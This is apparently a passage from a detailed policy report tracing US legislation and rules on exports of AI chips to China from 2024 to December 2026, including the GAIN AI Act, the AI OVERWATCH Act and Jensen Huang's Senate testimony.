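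The version that passed differed from SA 3714. *"America First" for AI Chips*, a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, lists an additional certification, that foreign buyers would not use the chips to compete with Americans outside the buyers' home market. Tom's Hardware had found the same condition in the draft released on September 2. Chipmakers would have found it very hard to certify this honestly, since they have little control over where a cloud company finds customers years later. The passed version still aimed at China and similar countries, judging by how its sponsor and most of the press described it. Export Compliance Daily's *Key Senator Eyes Adding Export Control, Sanctions Provisions to NDAA* (2025) reported that Wicker's text gave American firms priority over buyers in China and other "countries of concern".

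Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi had proposed an amendment nearly identical to SA 3714 in the House, but it never got a floor vote. The House passed its defense bill without it on September 10, according to Akin's *House/Senate Advance AI Provisions Via NDAA, Kicking Off Conference Process*. The Senate's negotiators would therefore have to persuade the House to accept a provision it had never voted on.

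The sponsors then made the Act more practical and introduced it as separate bills. Moolenaar introduced H.R. 5885, the U.S. House of Representatives' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), on October 31, and Banks introduced S. 3150, the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), on November 6. The Senate bill's sponsors included Warren, Cotton and the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer.

Both bills dropped the general license requirement and covered only chips designed or marketed for data centers. They replaced the intelligence director's assessment with a fixed list of countries, mainly those under US arms embargoes, plus Hong Kong and Macau. This made it clear that orders from allied companies were safe. SA 3714 had applied based only on where the chips were going, but the new bills also covered any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a listed country. Nvidia would therefore have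 to offer its chips to Americans before selling them to a Chinese company's data center in Malaysia.

A backlog now meant formal orders that a company could not fill within normal delivery times. The company needed to consider only the next 12 months, using information it already had. American buyers had to take real steps to complete a purchase within 15 business days of requesting it. Unlike the House bill, the Senate bill also protected prices, customers' names and contract terms from forced disclosure.

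Neither bill kept the policy of denying licenses for chips with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more. Both used that threshold only as one way for a chip to count as advanced, so the new versions set no upper limit on the performance of chips China could buy if Americans declined them.

The bills also would have let "trusted" American companies send chips to countries that were not on the list without the licenses that two existing rules require, as long as the companies continued to own and control the chips. To qualify, a company would have to meet security standards, keep at least half of its computing power in the United States, and be no more than 10 percent owned by owners from listed countries.

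Microsoft and Amazon, which buy enormous numbers of chips and build data centers around the world, supported the Act. It would have put them ahead of Chinese competitors for new chips, and the exemption would have spared them some licenses. Smaller buyers had reason to keep quiet. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supported the Act, told Transformer that Nvidia could move its critics "to the back of the line".

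### The arguments over shortage, power and price

The economic case for the Act depended on American buyers having to wait for chips. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) urged Congress to "serve U.S. needs first" and then consider exports. Gregory Allen, an adviser at CSIS, told Transformer that demand for Nvidia's chips had far exceeded supply since 2022, so any chip sold to China would have meant one fewer for buyers elsewhere. Huang seemed to agree when he told investors that "everything is sold out".

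Nvidia later distinguished selling chips from renting them through the cloud. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, similarly argued that a busy rental market does not prove that Nvidia cannot supply more chips, and that waits of several months may be normal for such products. The trade lawyer Thomas Howell, in a commentary for CSIS, quoted White House science adviser Michael Kratsios as saying in July that there were "more than enough chips" for the next couple of years.

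Nvidia also said that selling H20s had no effect on its supply of other products. Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund replied that the H20 and Blackwell chips share components and factories, so Nvidia could make more Blackwells instead. Both could be right, because selling H20s already in stock doesn't reduce the supply of Blackwells for American buyers, but making new H20s does if the factories are full.

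Nvidia said the Act would "solve a problem that does not exist", in a statement quoted in Reason's *The GAIN AI Act Looks More Like Protectionism Than National Security* (2025). If that was right, Nvidia could have signed the certificates, with a delay of about three weeks on each sale. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) said the requirements would be "impossible to comply with as a practical matter". That objection was reasonable in September, when a company had to certify that it could not foresee a backlog at any time in the future, but it was much weaker against the November bills.

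Other critics thought chips were the wrong thing to worry about. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) recommended more clean energy for data centers instead. If American companies lack the electricity to run more chips, getting them sooner won't help much, so few companies would answer a public offer and the sale to China could go ahead. But companies order chips long before their data centers are ready, and those orders could create a backlog that blocked sales to China while the chips sat unused in the United States.

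Brookings also argued that the Act would keep American chipmakers from getting fair market prices. Under SA 3714, an American buyer had to match the Chinese buyer's price, so Nvidia would not have lost money on that sale. But every customer and competitor could have seen the price and used it in later negotiations. By the time Brookings published its commentary in December, the Senate bill had ruled out forced disclosure. However, the bill no longer explicitly required Americans to match the Chinese buyer's terms, and it left BIS to decide what sellers would have to reveal. A buyer would probably still need to learn the price at some point to exercise a right of first refusal.

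Howell mainly complained that the Act was protectionist because it rationed weaker chips that were "not otherwise restricted for Chinese users". He was wrong about the H20, which had needed a license since April, but correct that the right of first refusal had little to do with how dangerous a chip was. China's access would have depended on American demand, shrinking as demand rose and growing as it fell. The 4,800 policy was the part of the amendment most clearly about security, and the sponsors had removed it. Supporters who wanted China to have fewer chips could still expect the Act to work as long as American demand stayed high.

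David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, worried more about Huawei. He argued that China was quickly reducing its reliance on American chips and that export restrictions would help Huawei win customers worldwide. Kessler's low estimate of Huawei's output suggests that Chinese companies could not have replaced Nvidia quickly. Sacks's argument was stronger over the long term, since a guaranteed home market would help Huawei improve. His concern about losing customers in allied countries did not apply to the November bills.

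### Defeat in December

Since September, Sacks had been urging Senate Republicans to drop the Act. By November 20, White House officials were asking members of Congress to reject it, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025). Nvidia had also been lobbying against the Act and compared it to the Biden administration's diffusion rule, which the company called "doomer science fiction".

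In early December, Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) reported that negotiators were likely to leave the Act out. The final text, which the House Armed Services Committee released on the night of December 7, did not include it. The White House did not get everything it wanted, because negotiators also left out a ban on state AI laws that Trump supported, MeriTalk reported.

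The defense bill that became law instead gave the Treasury Department authority to prohibit some American investments in Chinese technology, including AI and advanced chips, and to require notice of others. The Senate had adopted an amendment on such investments from John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, in October. The law also ordered the Defense Department to keep DeepSeek's AI off its systems. These measures may make it harder for Chinese AI companies to raise money and win American government customers, but they do not limit how many chips Nvidia can sell to those companies.

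### The H200 decision and the January 2026 rule

On December 8, the day after the negotiators released their text, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China and that the US government would take 25 percent of the proceeds. The H200's total processing performance is about 15,800, more than three times the level at which SA 3714 called for BIS to deny licenses.

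BIS put the decision into a rule in January 2026. It had previously presumed it would deny licenses for such chips. Under the rule, it would consider each application for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Exporters would have to certify that their sales to China would not delay American orders or take production capacity from American customers. These conditions closely resemble the GAIN AI Act's certificates on backlog and capacity, and Senator Jim Banks (2026) said the rule incorporated the Act's "core principles".

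However, the rule did not include the right of first refusal. Nvidia does not have to announce a planned sale or wait 15 business days, and an American company that wants the chips has no right to buy them first. The company must rely on BIS to check whether Nvidia's certifications are accurate.

In other ways the rule is stricter than the Act. For each chip model, the total computing power a company ships to China cannot exceed half of what it ships to American customers. If Nvidia sold 400,000 H200s in the United States, it could sell no more than 200,000 in China, even if no American customer was waiting for one. The rule also requires that an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips and that Chinese buyers have procedures to prevent unauthorized remote use.

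BIS can change or withdraw the rule without congressional approval. Banks has since backed the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would write the rule's limits into law.

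## Bills to extend the controls and fix them in law, 2024 to December 2026

The GAIN AI Act was about who could buy a chip first. Other bills would have changed what BIS could control or limited what an administration could allow. None had become law by early December 2026, but congressional leaders had agreed to put three of them in the annual defense bill.

### Two bills to widen BIS's authority

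BIS could stop Nvidia from shipping a chip to China, but it lacked clear authority to stop an American company from exporting an AI model trained on such chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024) warned that a leading developer could sell China its most powerful system without applying for a license. McCaul introduced the ENFORCE Act on May 8, 2024, with Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi among its sponsors.

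The *ENFORCE Act* (2024), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would have amended ECRA to let the president require a license to export a "covered artificial intelligence system". That term included a model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs. The president could also have required Americans anywhere in the world to get a license before helping to develop or operate such a system. BIS could therefore have controlled an American engineer's work for a Chinese laboratory as well as the export of model weights.

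The Commerce Department would have had a year to define which systems were covered. Until then, the bill would have covered any system with capabilities that posed a serious risk to national security, or that someone could foreseeably modify to have them. Examples in the bill included making it much easier to build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. Adding safeguards would not have exempted a system. The licensing power would also have extended to items outside ECRA's normal controls, which could have included models that anyone can download.

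The committee approved an amended version by 43 votes to 3 on May 22, 2024, the last action listed by the legislative tracker Open States. The bill died when that Congress ended in January 2025. Less than two weeks later, BIS issued the diffusion rule, which also required licenses to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. BIS was able to do this without the bill, so the gap in its legal authority was probably narrower than the committee believed. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, which ended the control on model weights.

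Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, proposed the Remote Access Security Act to let BIS regulate remote access to chips. ECRA covers exports, reexports and transfers within a country, but no chip moves when a Chinese company rents one abroad. BIS does not consider cloud computing services to be exports, according to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), a trade law summary. Lawler's first version passed the House in 2024 and died in the Senate without a vote, according to Caixin Global's *US House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). He introduced a new version in April 2025. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51 to 0, and the House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026.

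The version of the *Remote Access Security Act* that passed defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location from the item. The use counts only if the Commerce secretary determines that it could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill adds the term to ECRA's sections on licensing and penalties, so BIS could punish both a cloud company that provided access and the customer who used it.

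House members described the bill inaccurately in the debate printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, said it covered people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but the definition includes foreigners from any country. Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, said it "demands that the administration act", but BIS could leave the new power unused.

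Amo's main complaint was that Trump had rescinded the diffusion rule, which dealt with remote access, without replacing it. The bill would not have prevented this. Commerce would have to inform two congressional committees about planned rules on remote access, but it would not need their approval or have to write any rules.

FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) endorsed the House bill and its Senate companion as a way to close a "dangerous loophole". Caixin Global reported that technology companies expected having to check their customers' identities to raise costs and cause privacy problems. According to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, the House bill stalled in the Senate Banking Committee.

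### The SAFE Chips and AI OVERWATCH Acts

Senators Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, introduced the SAFE Chips Act on December 4, 2025. The bill would have required BIS to deny licenses for 30 months for any AI chip more advanced than those China could already buy. The H20 was then roughly the limit of what China could buy, so the bill would have blocked both the H200 and Blackwell. Trump announced the H200 sales four days later.

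Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who succeeded McCaul as chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act. The bill would let Congress review chip licenses much as it reviews major arms sales. The committee approved a version with a two-year ban on sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other "countries of concern". Banks led the Senate version, which cut the ban to 18 months, according to *Tech* (2026), a news report that he reposted.

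| | SAFE Chips Act | AI OVERWATCH Act, House version | AI OVERWATCH Act, Senate version of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips China could not buy | The H200, Blackwell and anything else above the existing limit | Blackwell-class chips | Blackwell-class chips |
| Length of the ban | 30 months | Two years | 18 months |
| Role of Congress | A briefing a month before any later change in the rules | 30 days to block a license for weaker AI chips | A certification from Commerce before it licenses weaker AI chips |
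| Administration's discretion | None over the banned chips | Could license weaker chips unless Congress blocked the sale | Could license weaker chips if it made the certification |

The two bills differ most on the H200. The SAFE Chips Act would have reversed Trump's decision on the chip, whereas the AI OVERWATCH Act would leave that decision in place and is meant to stop him from going further. Senator Jim Banks said his bill would codify the administration's January 2026 rule. The H200 falls under that rule's performance limit of 21,000, while Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, scores about 36,000.

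If Congress had passed the SAFE Chips Act in December 2025, its ban would have ended in June 2028. The shorter, 18-month ban would end in the same month if it began in December 2026.

Under the Senate version, Commerce would have to certify to Congress that sales of weaker chips would not reduce American supply, divert foreign factory capacity, break existing rules on users or help unauthorized people gain remote access. The January rule already requires exporters to make similar promises, but the bill would make the department vouch for them, so Congress could question an official if they proved false. The bill would also prohibit blanket approvals.

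By December the Senate measure gave Congress 30 days to block a license, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Banks's July summary had not mentioned this power. It would be hard to use, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot overturn executive decisions without giving the president a chance to veto. To stop a license, both chambers would have to pass a resolution within 30 days and then either get the president's signature or override his veto with two-thirds majorities. Congress has never blocked an arms sale this way. In 2019 it passed resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override him.

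The review could still matter, because Congress would learn about a sale before it happened. In November 2026, Mast had to release licensing records himself to make the size of the approved sales public. The records showed that Commerce had licensed the sale of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Tencent and its subsidiaries could buy 150,000 of them and Alibaba 75,000. The Defense Department lists both as Chinese military companies, although it added some of the approved buyers to the list only after they got their licenses.

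Commerce approved about a quarter of the 3.4 million chips that companies had asked to send, a much lower share than the approval rates McCaul's staff had criticized. It was not clear how many of the approved chips had reached China.

### Should Congress fix the limits in law?

The best argument for codifying the controls is the H20, which the administration restricted before reversing itself within three months. It later loosened its policy on the H200 just as easily. An administration can make such changes without Congress, but it would need a new law to lift a statutory ban early. Banks presents his bill as support for Trump's policy, while Amo and other Democrats want to restrain Trump. Both sides can back the same text because it holds the administration to a limit that the administration says it already favors.

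David Feith, a former National Security Council official, supported strong controls on broader grounds. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, Feith (2026) called them important to preserving America's technological, economic and security advantages. His argument supports having controls, but not necessarily putting their details in a statute.

A fixed limit becomes outdated as chips improve. Moolenaar recognized this in 2025, when he proposed a limit that would rise with the quality of Chinese chips. Congress also moves more slowly than chip designers. Lawler's bill on remote access was still not law more than two years after he first proposed it, while Nvidia's engineers reportedly needed about a month to design a chip that fit the 2022 rule. If a company finds a way around a statutory definition, BIS may be able to respond with its own rule,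 since the bills don't limit how far it can tighten the controls. A ban that is no longer useful would be harder to fix, because the bills do limit how far BIS can loosen them.

The bans' short terms partly address the risk of restricting outdated chips. Nvidia announced Blackwell in March 2024, so the chips will be more than four years old by June 2028, and Congress would have to decide again whether they were worth restricting. But the short terms also mean the law would protect only temporarily against a change of policy.

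Huang has opposed the limits on commercial grounds. He told senators in December 2026 that American companies should be able to sell older generations of chips abroad if the government permits it (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). His written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), argued that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI systems on American technology. Sacks had earlier warned that restrictions would drive customers to Huawei. Treasury Secretary Bessent had treated the H20 controls as something to trade in talks with China, and a statute would make that much harder.

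A ban on selling Blackwell chips to China would cost Nvidia little at first, because it already could not sell them there. Faisal reported that the company had told investors to expect no revenue from China and had stopped selling licensed H200s, though it earned $2.4 billion there in its latest quarter from less advanced chips. Nvidia would lose more later if Huawei used the time to improve.

The MATCH Act would restrict sales to China of the machines used to make advanced chips, including those of the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Allied governments would have 150 days to bring their controls into line, according to Faisal. Denying China American chips gives Huawei more customers, but Huawei can serve them only if Chinese factories can make enough chips. The MATCH Act therefore addresses Sacks's objection better than a chip ban alone could. It would also impose much of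 the cost on allies, since ASML expects to get about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue from China.

### The fiscal 2027 defense bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved versions of the AI OVERWATCH, MATCH and Chip Security Acts by July 2026. In the Senate, the chip bills fell under the Banking Committee, whose chairman, South Carolina Republican Tim Scott, had not endorsed them. At a hearing in June, Warren and other members called for a vote on chip legislation, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026). She and Banks were also pushing to attach the three bills to the defense bill.

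On July 14 Banks announced that he had "secured" his bill's inclusion, but the Senate had not yet voted on the manager's amendment that contained it and the other two. Democrats voted the same day against opening debate on the defense bill because of its cost and the Iran war, *Tech* reported. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's bill with the one approved by the Senate Armed Services Committee, which suggests that the full Senate had not passed its own.

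The Chinese government denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that the two companies were lobbying the Trump administration in September to remove or weaken the measures. The same approach had worked against the GAIN AI Act in 2025.

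It became harder to repeat in November, when Huang resigned over an affair with Alice Huang, the former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore customer. US intelligence officials reportedly suspected her of ties to Chinese intelligence. Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) predicted that the episode would help the three measures, which were still only being considered for the defense bill.

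### The hearing of December 3

Members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Select Committee questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours on December 1. Two days later he testified in public before the Senate Banking Committee.

"Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told Scott. In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted to China. He now said the diversion happened after Nvidia had sold its chips to computer makers, and that he believed the company had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them.

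Senators tested that claim by asking about Megaspeed, which rents out computing power. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025 after inspecting its data centers. Huang told Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, that Megaspeed had seemed reluctant to let Nvidia examine some of the equipment (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Warren accused him of lying about diversion. He replied that he had believed, and still believed, that Megaspeed had not diverted chips.

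The inspections show that Nvidia had serious doubts about a customer within weeks of Huang's public assurance, but not that he knew of any diversion when he gave it. He also told Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, that Nvidia was still investigating companies linked to Megaspeed, including some it had learned about only from recent news reports, so the company had not fully known whom it was dealing with.

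Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO's smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026) reports that Warren and Banks had already asked Lutnick in March to investigate whether Huang's remarks on smuggling influenced the decision to license sales to China. At the hearing, Warren also questioned whether Nvidia's license applications had accurately described the risk that China's military would use the company's chips. Huang said Nvidia had argued that the military was unlikely to depend on American technology.

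A Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. That assurance may not mean much, since Huang told Warren that he could not recall any federal official questioning him about smuggling and that, to his knowledge, no law enforcement agency had asked him to preserve or hand over records (CBS News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*).

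Selling Blackwells to China is already forbidden, so a ban on those sales would not solve the problems that senators spent much of the hearing on. Scott cited reports of Chinese developers remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). When Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked about companies that rent out computing power, Huang said it was hard to know who used the chips because "they're not my customers".

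The Chip Security Act's location checks could reveal a smuggled chip but not a remote user. Faisal reported that the Senate's AI OVERWATCH text now also addresses remote access from overseas data centers, in language backed by Pennsylvania Republican Dave McCormick. Part of Lawler's idea may become law even if his bill does not. Nvidia had announced that week that it would require some cloud customers outside the United States to adopt its previously optional tracking software, though Huang warned that not every customer or country would accept it.

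Scott endorsed the chip measures for the first time on the day of the hearing, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quoted Politico. Faisal described Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, since House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three measures. Faisal also reported that negotiators had softened the MATCH Act so that ASML and similar companies would need American permission to service restricted machines in China. An earlier version would have banned such work.

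The White House had taken no public position on the bills as of July. After the hearing, its spokesman Matthew Middleton said the administration had consistently wanted the most advanced chips to go to American companies and not to Chinese shell companies. His statement is compatible with the Blackwell ban, but he did not endorse the bills or address the review of other licenses.

Darrell West of Brookings told Marketplace that Trump would have to accept almost anything in the defense bill because he wanted the military spending and money for the Iran war. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass as high as 65 percent, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Negotiators had removed the GAIN AI Act before Trump had to decide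 whether to veto it. They could still do the same to these measures, although Scott's support and the leaders' agreement made that less likely than in 2025.

Negotiators had not released the final text by December 5. By then, the Banking Committee had authorized a subpoena for Lutnick in case he failed to appear at a December 17 hearing, which he said he would attend.
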